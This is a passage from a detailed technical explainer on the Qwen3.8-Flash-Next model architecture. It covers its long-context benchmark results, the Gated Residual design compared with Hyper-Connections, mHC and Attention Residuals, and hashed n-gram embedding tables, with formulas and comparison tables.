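The MRCR scores suggest that it can do so only for some tasks. With QSA, the score falls from 93 at 256K tokens to 41 at 512K and 26 at a million. A model that found all eight answers but picked one at random would score at least 12.5 on average. Flash-Next therefore does better than random guessing at a million tokens, but it usually fails to return the right text.

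Full attention does even worse, so QSA isn't the cause. A more likely cause is that continued pretraining used sequences of only 256K tokens, and longer contexts depend on rescaled position angles. The sharp drop just past 256K tokens fits this explanation.

The RULER result is much better, with a score of 93 between 512K and a million tokens. The two results are compatible because a fact that stands out from its surroundings is easier to find than one of eight similar passages. The technical report's average for the two tests, 80.9 with QSA, hides this difference.

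MRCR may be the more relevant test for agents, because an agent's context often contains several versions of the same file and many similar error messages, and the agent has to know which one is current. Qwen ran its main coding benchmarks with a 256K-token window, according to the model card that Unsloth reproduces.

There is little outside evidence on long contexts so far. NVIDIA (2026) tested the finished model on AA-LCR, a benchmark of questions about document collections totaling roughly 100,000 tokens. The model scored 71.9 with 8-bit weights and 74.1 with 4-bit weights. That length is well within the model's native range, so the scores don't show how well it handles a million tokens.

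One user on the model's Hugging Face page complained that a 4-bit version was terrible beyond 150,000 tokens, and asked about a report that raising the number of selected tokens had stopped hallucinations. A single complaint about a compressed model isn't strong evidence against QSA, but the suggested fix is easy to test because the token budget is a setting in the serving software. Anyone with the hardware could run MRCR with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 selected tokens. If the scores rose with the budget, the indexer would be missing relevant blocks, but if they stayed the same, the cause would most likely be the position encoding.

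## What does the Gated Residual change between layers?

The Gated Residual (GR) replaces the single residual stream with four parallel branches. Each sublayer (a layer's token mixing or its experts) reads all four through a learned gate, then adds its output to each branch in a different amount. In Qwen's small test models, an earlier design from DeepSeek raised benchmark scores almost as much as GR did, so the main reasons to prefer GR are stability and efficiency.

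### What goes wrong with a single stream

Flash-Next has 96 sublayers. If they all added their outputs to a single stream, and these outputs were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions, the sum of *k* outputs would be √*k* times as long as each one, so each would have a relative size of 1/√*k* after normalization. The first output would have a relative size of 0.71 when added to the embedding, but about 0.10 by the last sublayer. Moonshot AI's Kimi team calls this effect dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). A late sublayer can learn to amplify the directions that an early feature uses, but this also amplifies whatever other sublayers have since written there.

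*Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance, 2024) describes a related problem. Normalizing before each sublayer keeps training stable, but the inputs of neighbouring deep layers become very similar, so additional layers contribute little. Normalizing after each sublayer avoids this but weakens the training signal that reaches the early layers. Both arrangements fix in advance how strongly a layer's input and output combine, and the paper proposes learning this strength instead.

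### Four branches with fixed weights

The Qwen Team first tested how much width alone contributes, using a simplified version of an earlier method called AltUp. With *R*₁ to *R*₄ for the branches, *x* for a sublayer's input and *y* for its output, the rule is

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{4} h_i R_i, \qquad R_i' = \begin{cases} R_i + y & \text{if it is branch } i\text{'s turn} \\ R_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

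Each sublayer has its own four learned weights *h*, which are the same for every token. Each branch receives only 24 of the 96 outputs, which reduces competition within it, and each sublayer can weight the branches differently. On a 25B-A3B model trained on 400 billion tokens, this lowered the loss by roughly 0.01.

Zhu and colleagues got weaker results with the original AltUp. Their 1B model with two branches was ahead of one with an ordinary stream early in training but finished with a higher loss, 2.827 compared with 2.811. Qwen's version has four branches and a simpler update, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

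### Hyper-Connections and the mixing problem

Hyper-Connections generalise this rule. Each sublayer has four read weights *a*, four write weights *b* and a 4 × 4 matrix *M* that mixes the branches with each other:

$$x = \sum_{i} a_i R_i, \qquad R_i' = \sum_{j} M_{ij} R_j + b_i\, y$$

All branches start as copies of the token's embedding, and the model adds them up at the end. In the static version, the weights are the same for every token. In the dynamic version, each sublayer adds a correction to these weights, computed from the current contents of the branches.

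Zhu and colleagues found that a 7B-parameter mixture-of-experts model with the dynamic version of Hyper-Connections converged 1.8 times as fast as the baseline and ended with a training loss about 0.027 lower. They also varied the number of branches in 1B models. The average benchmark score was 62.5 for an ordinary stream, 62.3 for Hyper-Connections with one branch, 63.0 with two, 63.8 with four and 62.8 with eight. DeepSeek and Qwen also chose four branches.

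The mixing matrix can make large models unstable to train. A feature from an early sublayer passes through every later mixing matrix before a late sublayer reads it. If each matrix enlarged the feature by 9%, 96 of them would enlarge it by a factor of almost 4,000. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured enlargement by a factor of up to 3,000 in a 27B model at DeepSeek, and the model's loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps.

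Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC) addresses this by allowing only matrices that have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each add up to 1. For example, if two branches hold the values 10 and 2, and a matrix keeps 70% of each and swaps the other 30%, the new values are 7.6 and 4.4, and the total is still 12. Multiplying such matrices together gives another matrix of the same kind, so the gains can't compound. To produce such a matrix, the software exponentiates the raw entries, then rescales the rows and columns in turn 20 times. The result is only approximate, but the largest gain in the 27B model fell to about 1.6.

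The 27B model's final loss was 0.021 lower with mHC than with an ordinary residual stream, and training took 6.7% longer in DeepSeek's large-scale runs. DeepSeek has since used mHC in a released model series, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes.

### How the Gated Residual reads and writes

GR keeps the four branches, drops the mixing matrix and puts most of its parameters into the read. It grew out of GatedNorm, an extension of normalization that Qwen researchers had developed separately:

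$$\mathrm{GatedNorm}(u) = \mathrm{Norm}(u) \odot \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1\,\mathrm{Norm}(u))\big)$$

*W*₁ compresses the normalized vector to a shorter one, *W*₂ expands it again, and the sigmoid σ turns the result into a gate between 0 and 1 for each of the vector's 2,560 positions, or channels. A sublayer can therefore scale down individual channels differently for each token.

GR applies the same operation to all four branches together. It first normalizes each branch separately and then computes the gates *G* and the sublayer's input *x*:

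$$\hat R_i = \mathrm{Norm}(R_i), \qquad G = \sigma\big(W_u\,\mathrm{SiLU}(\tfrac14 W_d \hat R)\big), \qquad x = \frac14 \sum_{i=1}^{4} G_i \odot \hat R_i$$

*R̂* without an index is the four normalized branches joined into one vector of 10,240 numbers. *W*d reduces it to 320 numbers, the bottleneck size that SemiAnalysis gives from the model card, and *W*u expands these into 10,240 gates. A single full matrix would have 105 million parameters, while the two narrow ones together have 6.6 million. Because this step already normalizes the input, the sublayer needs no other normalization.

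After the sublayer has computed its output *y*, GR adds it to every branch, scaled by one number per branch:

$$s = 2\,\sigma\big(\tfrac14 W_w \hat R\big), \qquad R_i' = R_i + s_i\, y$$

Each *s* is between 0 and 2. At the start of training it is close to 1, so every branch behaves much like an ordinary residual stream.

Gating each channel on reading lets a sublayer take one channel from a branch without the others. For example, suppose two branches contain (1.2, 0.4) and (−0.6, 1.3), and a sublayer needs the first channel of the first branch and the second channel of the second. One weight per branch would let in some of the −0.6 along with the 1.3, while a gate for each channel can let in only the 1.2 and the 1.3.

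The same refinement on the write side gave almost no improvement, so the Qwen Team kept one number per branch there. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* doesn't explain the difference. Finer control over writing probably adds little because later sublayers can already suppress any unwanted channel when they read.

The team also chose sigmoid gates, which gave a lower loss and more stable training than the tanh function in the original Hyper-Connections. They computed the gates from all four branches, which worked better than using only the last branch or a pooled version. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, supports this second choice. Making each branch's weight depend on that branch alone raised the loss by 0.001 when done for reading and by 0.003 when done for writing.

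### A tiny change in loss, two points on benchmarks

The Qwen Team compared four designs on 25B-A3B models, each trained on 560 billion tokens. The average covers the same nine benchmarks as the comparison of GDN with full attention:

| Design | Loss | MMLU-Pro | MATH | MMMLU | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single stream | 1.617 | 38.40 | 53.92 | 51.26 | 50.91 |
| mHC, static | 1.596 | 43.69 | 55.08 | 52.78 | 52.49 |
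| mHC, dynamic | 1.594 | 45.84 | 59.54 | 56.61 | 54.47 |
| GR | 1.590 | 46.02 | 61.18 | 56.19 | 54.66 |

Replacing the single stream with static mHC lowered the loss by 0.021 and raised the average by 1.58 points. Making the weights depend on the token then lowered the loss by only 0.002 but raised the average by another 1.98 points. A team that looked only at the loss would probably have rejected the dynamic version.

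All nine scores rose in the second step, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but nearly half of the total gain came from MATH and MMMLU, and there are no repeated runs. Zhu and colleagues had made the same change in their 1B models and saw a more ordinary pattern. With four branches, the dynamic version lowered the loss by 0.010 and raised the average score by 0.2 points, or by 0.8 without the tanh function. Token-dependent weights therefore seem to help in general, but the striking mismatch between loss and benchmarks may be particular to Qwen's models and tests.

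GR and dynamic mHC are practically tied. GR is 0.19 points ahead on average and scores higher on five of the nine tests. Its loss is 0.004 lower, which is more than the team's usual noise, but the previous comparison is a reason not to read much into that difference.

### Does a widened stream need mixing?

DeepSeek and Qwen reached opposite conclusions about the mixing matrix. When Xie and colleagues added the parts of Hyper-Connections one at a time, mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and adding the learned read and write weights brought the total reduction to only 0.027. The Qwen Team found that mixing brought no significant improvement once the read and write were expressive enough.

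Zhang and colleagues resolved most of this disagreement by testing the combinations separately. They trained models with 15B parameters, of which 1B are active, and averaged five benchmarks:

| Read and write weights | Mixing | Loss | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single stream | – | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Fixed | constrained | 1.678 | 52.5 |
| Fixed | unconstrained | 1.660 | 56.0 |
| Learned | none | 1.660 | 55.4 |
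| Learned | constrained (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Learned | unconstrained | 1.657 | 56.2 |

Unconstrained mixing and learned read and write weights can each produce nearly the same gain. Xie and colleagues added mixing first, so it was credited with most of the improvement. They also used the original, unconstrained matrices, and the constraint removes most of the benefit.

The second row of the table follows from simple algebra. In that model, each sublayer reads the plain average of the branches and adds its full output to all of them. Since every column of a constrained matrix adds up to one, mixing leaves the average unchanged:

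$$\frac14 \sum_i R_i' = \frac14 \sum_j \Big(\sum_i M_{ij}\Big) R_j + y = \frac14 \sum_j R_j + y$$

The average of the branches therefore develops exactly like an ordinary residual stream, regardless of the mixing matrix. Constrained mixing can help only when the read or write weights differ between branches, and those weights already give the model most of the gain without mixing.

The study also supports Qwen's concern about stability. Zhang and colleagues trained 230B-A6B models at ten times the normal learning rate. With mHC, the gradient (the signal the optimizer uses to adjust the parameters) spiked to about 1.9 million times its unit scale, while the versions without mixing stayed within bounds. So mixing can destabilize training even with DeepSeek's constraint, at least under extreme conditions. GR's built-in gate also made loss spikes much rarer in Qwen's own stress tests. Tencent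 has dropped mixing in its Hy4 preview model too.

### Is GR really cheaper?

It is less clear that dropping the mixing matrix reduces memory traffic. According to the Qwen Team, doing so saves one full read of the four branches in every sublayer. This is true if separate programs mix the branches and add the new output, but Zhang and colleagues point out that an optimized version of mHC does both in a single pass. By their count, this version moves 18 vectors' worth of data per sublayer with or without mixing.

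Mixing still takes computing time. In their measurements, mHC made training 26.8% slower than a single stream when the token's vector had 1,024 numbers, compared with 10.1% for the version without mixing. At 6,144 numbers, both slowed it by about 7%. Flash-Next's vectors have 2,560 numbers, so dropping the matrix probably saved Qwen some training time.

GR's detailed gates add memory traffic in decode. By the published formulas, mHC would need about 0.25 million parameters per sublayer at Flash-Next's width, while GR has 6.6 million. Over 96 sublayers, GR therefore has 1.2 gigabytes of extra weights at 16 bits, which the accelerator has to fetch at every step. GR also skips one read of the branches, which saves 20 kilobytes per token in each sublayer, or about 2 megabytes per token overall. By this rough estimate, GR moves less data than mHC only when the accelerator processes more than about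 600 tokens together. Batches of that size are normal in training and prefill, but in decode they require a very busy server. The technical report gives no timings that compare the two.

Zhang and colleagues also developed SimpleHC, which computes the read and write weights for four sublayers at once. This halves the wide stream's memory traffic and cuts the training overhead at the largest width from about 7% to 2.4%. On 30B models, SimpleHC scored 63.1 on average, against 62.9 for mHC and 59.3 for a single stream. It relies on a single weight per branch, so Qwen could not apply it to GR's channel gates without changes.

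### The comparison with Attention Residuals

Moonshot AI's Kimi team took a different approach to dilution. In the design that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, proposed, each sublayer uses attention to choose among the outputs of earlier sublayers:

$$x_v = \sum_{u < v} \alpha_{uv}\, y_u, \qquad \sum_{u < v} \alpha_{uv} = 1$$

The weights α come from a softmax, as in ordinary attention, but this attention runs over the network's depth instead of the text's length. *Depth Memory* (2026) similarly interprets Hyper-Connections as a form of linear memory over depth. The choice between the two designs therefore resembles the one between GDN and full attention. Four branches are a fixed-size memory that summarises the earlier sublayers, while Attention Residuals keep every output separately.

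Storing every sublayer's output takes memory. In a network with 96 sublayers, the last one would draw on 96 vectors (95 outputs and the embedding), compared with four in GR. The Kimi team therefore also proposed a block version, which adds up the outputs of several consecutive sublayers and attends to the sums. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, reports that Attention Residuals add about 4% overhead in training and 2% in inference.

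The Qwen Team compared these designs with GR in a 28-layer model, with and without GatedNorm:

| Design | Loss | Loss with GatedNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Single stream | 1.789 | 1.787 |
| Attention Residuals, blocks of 4 sublayers | 1.773 | 1.768 |
| Attention Residuals, blocks of 2 sublayers | 1.770 | 1.766 |
| Attention Residuals, full | 1.762 | 1.758 |
| GR | – | 1.762 |

The full version with a gate reached a loss 0.004 lower than GR. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* calls GR level with the full version without a gate, but the gated version is the fairer comparison because GR has a gate built in. GR beat the block versions, and at 48 layers its loss was still lower than that of blocks of four sublayers (1.707 against 1.711).

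This comparison includes only losses. In the previous experiment, a loss difference of 0.002 accompanied a difference of 2 benchmark points, so gaps of 0.004 are weak evidence of which model would be more capable. Some outside evidence suggests that the block version works in practice. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes another sparse model, reports that blocks of eight sublayers lowered the loss by about 0.017 in models of 5B to 15B parameters. MMLU-Pro scores rose by about 3 points in both Russian and English. Qwen's smaller blocks lowered the loss by a similar amount, 0.016 to 0.019.

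### What the four branches carry

Because GR never mixes the branches, each one is simply the token's embedding plus a weighted sum of all earlier outputs. That makes it possible to calculate exactly how much of a sublayer's input came from each earlier sublayer. If sublayer *u* wrote the output *y* and sublayer *v* reads it later, its contribution is

$$a_{u \to v} = \frac14 \sum_{c=1}^{4} G_c^{(v)} \odot \gamma_c \odot \frac{s_c^{(u)}\, y^{(u)}}{\mathrm{rms}(R_c^{(v)})}$$

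Here *s* is how strongly *u* wrote to branch *c*. The normalization divides by the root mean square and multiplies by the learned factors γ, and *G* is the gate that *v* used when reading. The Qwen Team calculated each contribution's share by dividing its length by the sum of all the lengths. It then compared a 20-layer model that uses GR with an otherwise identical single-stream model.

Numbering the layers from 0, some of the largest changes were:

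| From | To | Share, single stream | Share, GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, GDN | Layer 15, attention | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| Layer 0, experts | Layer 15 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Layer 0, experts | Layer 2 | 13.9% | 19.2% |

Thirty sublayers come before layer 15, so an equal split would give each of them about 3%. The first GDN output gets four times that. Its share also doesn't shrink with distance, staying between 7.2% and 13.8% for every reader from layer 10 to layer 19.

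One branch carries these long paths. Layer 0 writes to it heavily and later layers add very little, so the early output is barely diluted. The other three branches mostly connect nearby layers. The team found exactly one long-range branch in each of five GR checkpoints. Its typical path skipped 10.9 layers, compared with 3.4 to 3.9 for the other branches. The design does not assign these roles, and which branch becomes the long-range one is a matter of chance.

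In the last two rows of the table, layer 0's output reaches a nearby layer through one branch and a distant layer through another, each with its own strength. A single stream can't do this, because everything a layer writes to it fades at the same rate.

Most of the layers that take the largest shares from the long-range branch are attention layers. The team suggests that attention uses the branch to recover early information that the GDN layers have compressed away. This is plausible, since the first layer's output should still be close to the actual words. But a large share shows only that the information arrives, not that the model depends on it. The technical report doesn't include a more direct test, which would be to block the branch in a trained model and measure how much performance drops.

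Across all 780 pairs of sublayers, GR increased the shares of neighbouring layers by a total of 0.96 and those of layers more than 12 apart by 0.91, while paths that skip 2 to 12 layers lost 3.21. Shares add up to one for each reader, so the remaining 1.34 presumably went to paths within a single layer. GR therefore strengthens short and very long paths at the expense of those in between, but the average distance barely changed, from 3.91 to 3.97 layers.

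Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1B model with Hyper-Connections, where most layers relied on their immediate predecessors and a few of the first layers. But the early attention layers in their model had little long-range influence, while the most prominent long-range source in Qwen's model is the token-mixing output of layer 0, so the details seem to depend on the architecture.

### A failed shortcut, and smaller numbers

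The Qwen Team noticed that two of the four branches usually dominate in trained models. To reduce memory traffic, it also tried letting each sublayer read only the two branches with the highest gates.

In pretraining, the restriction looked promising because it barely changed loss or benchmark scores. After post-training, the model was clearly worse. As with the removal of position encoding from the attention layers, the problem appeared only at this stage, the most expensive one to test. The result was the same whether the team introduced the restriction at the start or midway through training, and varying it from layer to layer didn't help. The technical report gives no scores and doesn't explain the failure. The restriction may sometimes have cut off the long-range branch, which may matter more in the long reasoning and tool-use tasks of post-training than in ordinary text.

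*xHC* (2026) describes a related design that widens the stream further and updates only some of the branches at a time. The Qwen Team decided against it because of the memory it needs. Zhang and colleagues later measured a version with 16 branches, 4 of them active, which trained 27.7% slower than a single stream at their largest width.

Storing the branches in FP8 worked better. The gates limit how much a sublayer can write, so the values stay in a narrow range that 8 bits can represent well, and the team saw almost no loss in quality. FP8 reduces the memory for the four branches from 20 to 10 kilobytes per token, compared with 5 for a single stream at 16 bits. In the 4-bit version of the model, lesj0610 left the gate matrices uncompressed because compressing them would disturb the residual stream and save little memory.

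## What do 51 billion parameters of n-gram embeddings add?

The n-gram tables give the model a large store of vectors for short phrases and need almost no extra arithmetic. In Qwen's test models, adding tables to an otherwise unchanged network raised the average benchmark score by 2.5 points. But when the Qwen Team removed experts to make room for the tables, scores did not improve. The tables' advantage over experts is therefore that they work well from ordinary computer memory, while experts need the accelerator's much faster memory.

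### From a phrase to a vector

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive tokens. The model looks up an embedding for each single token, as usual, and at the second layer it also looks up embeddings for the pair and the triple of tokens that end at the current position. In "The capital of Peru is", the pair ending at "Peru" is "of Peru" and the triple is "capital of Peru". A vector for that triple could already contain much of what the model needs to predict "Lima".

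The tables can't have a row for every possible phrase. A vocabulary of 248,320 tokens allows 62 billion pairs and 15 quadrillion triples. At 2,560 numbers each, the pairs alone would need 158 trillion parameters. The model therefore uses a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any n-gram into a slot number in a table of limited size. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, use this formula for pairs:

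$$\text{slot} = (t_{i-1} \times V + t_i) \bmod M$$

Here *t* is a token's number, *V* is the vocabulary size, *M* is the number of slots, and mod means the remainder after division. Suppose there are ten tokens, numbered 0 to 9, and seven slots. The pair (3, 4) gives 34, which leaves a remainder of 6. The pair (1, 3) gives 13, which also leaves 6. The two pairs therefore share a row, which is called a hash collision.

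Using several hash functions, each with its own table, makes collisions less harmful. If a second table in the example has 11 slots, the same pairs go to slots 1 and 2. According to LMSYS, Flash-Next uses eight hash functions for pairs and eight for triples. Each function selects a row of 160 numbers from its table, and the model joins the 16 rows into one vector of 2,560 numbers.

The model card lists 20 million n-gram entries, about 80 times the tokenizer's vocabulary. If each of the 16 tables has that many rows, the total matches the published size:

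$$16 \times 20{,}000{,}000 \times 160 = 51.2 \text{ billion}$$

For each token, the model reads 2,560 of these numbers, or one in 20 million.

### What collisions do

About 3,000 possible pairs map to each row of a table, as do far more triples, though most never occur in real text. If the hash functions are independent, two particular pairs have a one in 20 million chance of sharing a row in any given table, and practically no chance of doing so in all eight. The joined vectors therefore almost always differ. Different phrases still share individual rows, so training on one phrase slightly changes the vectors of others.

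Liu and colleagues found that collisions between pairs rise sharply when the number of slots in the table is close to a whole multiple of the vocabulary size. In their formula, if there are exactly 30 times as many slots as tokens in the vocabulary, the first token of a pair affects the slot only through the remainder of its ID after division by 30. All pairs that end in "the" then share 30 slots, however many words can come before it. Flash-Next's 20 million entries are 80.5 times its vocabulary size, about as far from a whole multiple as possible. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* doesn't name the hash function or say whether this ratio was deliberate.

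### Checking the phrase against the context

A phrase can mean different things in different texts, and a collision can bring in something irrelevant. The model therefore compares the retrieved vector with the context before adding it. The Qwen Team took this gate from Engram, a lookup module that Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. If *e* is the retrieved vector and *R* with subscript *c* is one of the four residual branches, Engram computes

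$$g_c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{Norm}(R_c) \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(K_c\, e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad U_c = g_c\, V e$$

*K* and *V* are learned matrices (this *V* is unrelated to the vocabulary size above), and *d* is the length of the vectors. Each branch has its own *K* and gate, so the same phrase can affect one branch strongly and another hardly at all. If the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context, the gate is close to zero.

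A short convolution then combines the gated vectors with those from a few earlier positions, and the model adds the result to the branches. In Engram, the convolution reads four positions spaced three tokens apart, so it reaches back nine tokens. LMSYS's software also keeps nine past positions for this step, which suggests Flash-Next uses the same settings.

The matrices have about 33 million parameters in total, so the lookup adds only about 0.5% to the parameters the model uses per token.

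Cheng and colleagues plotted the gate values in a trained model. The gates opened mostly at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way".

### Fetching rows while layer 1 runs

Unlike the router, the hash functions use only the token numbers, so the software can work out which rows to fetch before the network starts on the token. It requests them from ordinary memory while the accelerator computes layer 1, and they arrive in time for layer 2. At 16 bits per number, the 16 rows take up 5 kilobytes however large the tables are, compared with 4.7 gigabytes for the routed experts for one token.

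LMSYS tested this on four H200 GPUs with one, two and four simultaneous requests. Moving the tables to ordinary memory reduced throughput by only 0.07% and did not change the output for four test prompts.

Cheng and colleagues tested a heavier load by attaching a 100-billion-parameter table to two small dense models and running 512 sequences. Throughput fell by 1.9% on the 4B model and 2.8% on the 8B model when their software fetched every row from main memory. A small share of phrases makes up most of any text, so keeping the common rows on the GPU should reduce the loss. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes moving such tables to a shared memory pool to reduce hardware costs.

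Training is harder with the tables in ordinary memory, because it has to change the rows as well as read them. SWIFT's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next Best Practice*, a guide to fine-tuning the model, warns that moving the tables there freezes them. Someone who moved them and expected to train all the parameters would leave 51 billion unchanged.

### Where the idea came from

Early statistical language models predicted the next word from counts of short word sequences, called n-grams, an approach that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. In 2022, N-Grammer brought n-gram lookups into the transformer. It converted the text into learned codes, then looked up sequences of those codes.

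Google's Gemma 3n, released in 2025, popularised per-layer embeddings, in which each layer has its own table for looking up single tokens. LMSYS confusingly uses the same name for Qwen's module, although Flash-Next has tables at only one layer and looks up n-grams. When Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of table at equal size, n-gram tables gave a lower loss. Putting n-gram tables at every layer brought no consistent further gain.

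Over-Encoding, another method from 2025, hashed n-grams of tokens much as Qwen does but added the vectors at the input, so the accelerator had no earlier layer to compute while it waited for the table rows. Engram moved the lookup deeper into the network and added the gate. In a test by Cheng and colleagues, Engram's loss fell faster than Over-Encoding's as the tables grew.

Cheng and colleagues argue that ordinary models waste their early layers on recognising phrases. They cite an earlier analysis of how a model processed "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the token "Wales", the first layers represented the country, the next ones represented a royal title, and only the sixth represented Diana. A lookup could supply some of this information immediately and leave more layers for other work. Consistent with this, the vectors at layer 5 of their model with Engram were most similar to those at about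 layer 12 of a model without it.

When the n-gram embedding tables were switched off in a trained model, it kept only 29–44% of its original score on tests of factual knowledge, but 81–93% on reading comprehension. The model had never learned to work without the tables, so the drop overstates how much knowledge only they could hold. Still, the large difference between the two kinds of test suggests that much of the factual knowledge was in the tables.

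### Which layer should have the tables?

The Qwen Team placed tables of the same total size at different layers of a test model. The average covers the same nine benchmarks as in the attention and residual experiments:

| Position of the tables | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No tables | 1.585 | 45.44 |
| Layer 1 | 1.541 | 47.30 |
| Layer 2 | 1.541 | 47.94 |
| Layer 3 | 1.543 | 46.76 |
| Layer 4 | 1.544 | 46.89 |
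| Layer 10 | 1.544 | 46.62 |
| Layer 15 | 1.543 | 47.37 |
| Layer 25 | 1.541 | 47.40 |
| Layers 2 and 15 | 1.541 | 47.01 |
| Layers 2 and 25 | 1.540 | 47.75 |

The tables clearly helped at every position, and splitting them between two layers was no better than keeping them at one. The differences between positions follow no pattern with depth, so much of layer 2's lead could be chance. (The averages are also 0.3 to 0.8 points below the plain means of the nine scores in the technical report, and the report doesn't explain why, but layer 2 comes first either way.) A stronger reason to choose layer 2 is that it is the earliest layer that leaves time to fetch the rows, and no other position scored higher.

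Cheng and colleagues also found layer 2 best for a single module, in a 12-layer model, but their loss rose as they moved the module deeper. They see layer 2 as a compromise between an early lookup, which saves the most work, and giving the gate some context, which layer 1 provides. Splitting the tables between layers 2 and 6 lowered their loss slightly, from 1.770 to 1.768, and they used two modules in their larger models. Qwen's results give no reason to split the tables.

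With the tables at layer 2, the model improved more on math and reasoning tests than on knowledge tests. It gained 4.8 points on both MATH and GSM8K and 4.2 on BBH, but only 1.9 on MMLU and 0.5 on SuperGPQA. This fits the idea that the tables free early layers for other work, although Qwen didn't test that explanation.

### Tables instead of experts

In the next experiment, the Qwen Team kept the total number of parameters fixed and removed experts as the tables grew. The last column is the plain mean of the nine benchmark scores in the technical report, two of which are Chinese knowledge tests:

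| Table size relative to the vocabulary | Share of parameters | Loss | Perplexity on other text | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tables | 0% | 1.202 | 5.55 | 58.5 |
| 5 times | 10% | 1.200 | 5.54 | 58.1 |
| 10 times | 25% | 1.197 | 5.55 | 58.2 |
| 30 times | 50% | 1.201 | 5.59 | 58.0 |

The loss was lowest with a quarter of the parameters in tables, but only by 0.005. Perplexity on text outside the training domain hardly changed, and the model without tables had the highest mean score. The differences in mean score are small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment shows neither a benefit nor clear harm.

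The technical report's percentages are a little odd. If tables of 30 times the vocabulary are half of the model, tables of ten times should be about a sixth of it, not a quarter, so the best share may be lower than reported.

### Tables on top of experts

The Qwen Team then kept all the experts and simply added tables. This makes the model larger, so it isn't a comparison at equal size, but it matches how Flash-Next uses them. The means below separate the two Chinese tests, C-Eval and CMMLU, from the other seven:

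| Table size relative to the vocabulary | Loss | Seven other tests | Two Chinese tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tables | 1.585 | 45.2 | 67.5 |
| 20 times | 1.553 | 48.0 | 72.0 |
| 50 times | 1.541 | 48.2 | 72.3 |
| 100 times | 1.534 | 47.9 | 73.2 |
| 200 times | 1.526 | 47.4 | 74.1 |

The loss fell with every increase in size. On the seven other tests, nearly all the gain came from the smallest tables, and the largest did slightly worse. A team that judged by loss alone would have chosen tables of at least 200 times the vocabulary, or about 127 billion parameters at Flash-Next's width. Flash-Next's factor of 80 is in the range where most scores had levelled off but the Chinese scores were still rising.

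The technical report doesn't explain the Chinese results, but other teams found similar ones. In equal-size comparisons, Engram raised C-Eval by 4.7 points and a test on classical Chinese poetry by 7.5. Liu and colleagues' tables raised C-Eval by 3.1 points, while MMLU fell by 0.8. The gains may come from the many names, idioms and quotations in these tests, which suit a phrase table because each is always written with the same few characters.

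The Qwen Team also tried to get more out of each table parameter by merging tokens that differ only in details such as capitalisation, dividing the space unequally between pairs and triples, and assigning slots by frequency. None of these brought a consistent gain, although Cheng and colleagues found merging tokens to be one of the three most valuable parts of Engram.

No experiment measures the effect of the n-gram embedding tables alone in the full-size model, because the comparison from the real training run added a refined Gated Residual at the same time.

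### Do embeddings beat experts?

Liu and colleagues, who work on the LongCat models at the Chinese company Meituan, argue that under certain conditions, n-gram tables are a better use of parameters than more experts. They trained pairs of models with equal numbers of parameters, one with n-gram tables and one with more experts. The model with tables performed better only when it already had so many experts that adding more helped little. It lost this advantage when the tables took up more than about half of the parameters. The tables helped wider models more and deeper models less.

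The team then trained a 68.5B model with 46% of its parameters in tables, and a second version with those parameters in experts. After 1.3 trillion tokens, the version with tables led on 9 of 11 benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues also compared models of equal size, so the three results can be set side by side:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of parameters in tables | 21% | 46% | 25% |
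| Training tokens per active parameter | about 70 | about 290–450 | 300 |
| Mean change in benchmark scores | +2.6 | +2.3 | −0.3 |

All three teams found that replacing some experts with tables lowers the loss and that replacing too many raises it again. They disagree about whether the lower loss leads to better answers. Engram's model scored higher on all 27 benchmarks, so chance can't explain that result.

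Training length might explain why Qwen's result differs from that of Cheng and colleagues, but not why it differs from that of Liu and colleagues, whose models trained for about as long as Qwen's. Another possible reason is that Qwen's test model had too few experts. Liu and colleagues found that adding experts to such a model helps more than adding tables. The technical report doesn't give the number of experts in this experiment. But Engram helped a model with only seven stored parameters for each active one, which is less sparse than any test model whose size Qwen reports.

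Implementation details may matter more than the mix of tables and experts. In early experiments by Liu and colleagues, the output of the first attention layer was about ten times as large as the embedding and drowned it out. Scaling up the embedding lowered the loss by 0.02, four times as much as the best mix did in Qwen's test.

The case for Flash-Next's tables doesn't depend on this dispute, because they didn't replace any experts. Even if a parameter in a table contributes no more than one in an expert, it takes far fewer resources to store and read. The tables make up 29% of the parameters in the main network and tables combined, well below the limit of one half that Liu and colleagues recommend.

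## How was the model trained, and what kept training stable?

The Qwen Team trained about 98% of the main network's parameters with Muon, an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of number by number. The team also used a larger batch and a higher learning rate than its Qwen3.5 recipe would have given. The full run had no loss spikes, and the team's experiments suggest that this stability came from both Muon and the gate in the Gated Residual (GR).

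### What Muon does differently from AdamW

For every weight, training calculates a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. AdamW treats each weight separately. It keeps a running average *m* of the weight's gradient *g* and another, *v*, of the squared gradient, and divides one by the root of the other:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}$$

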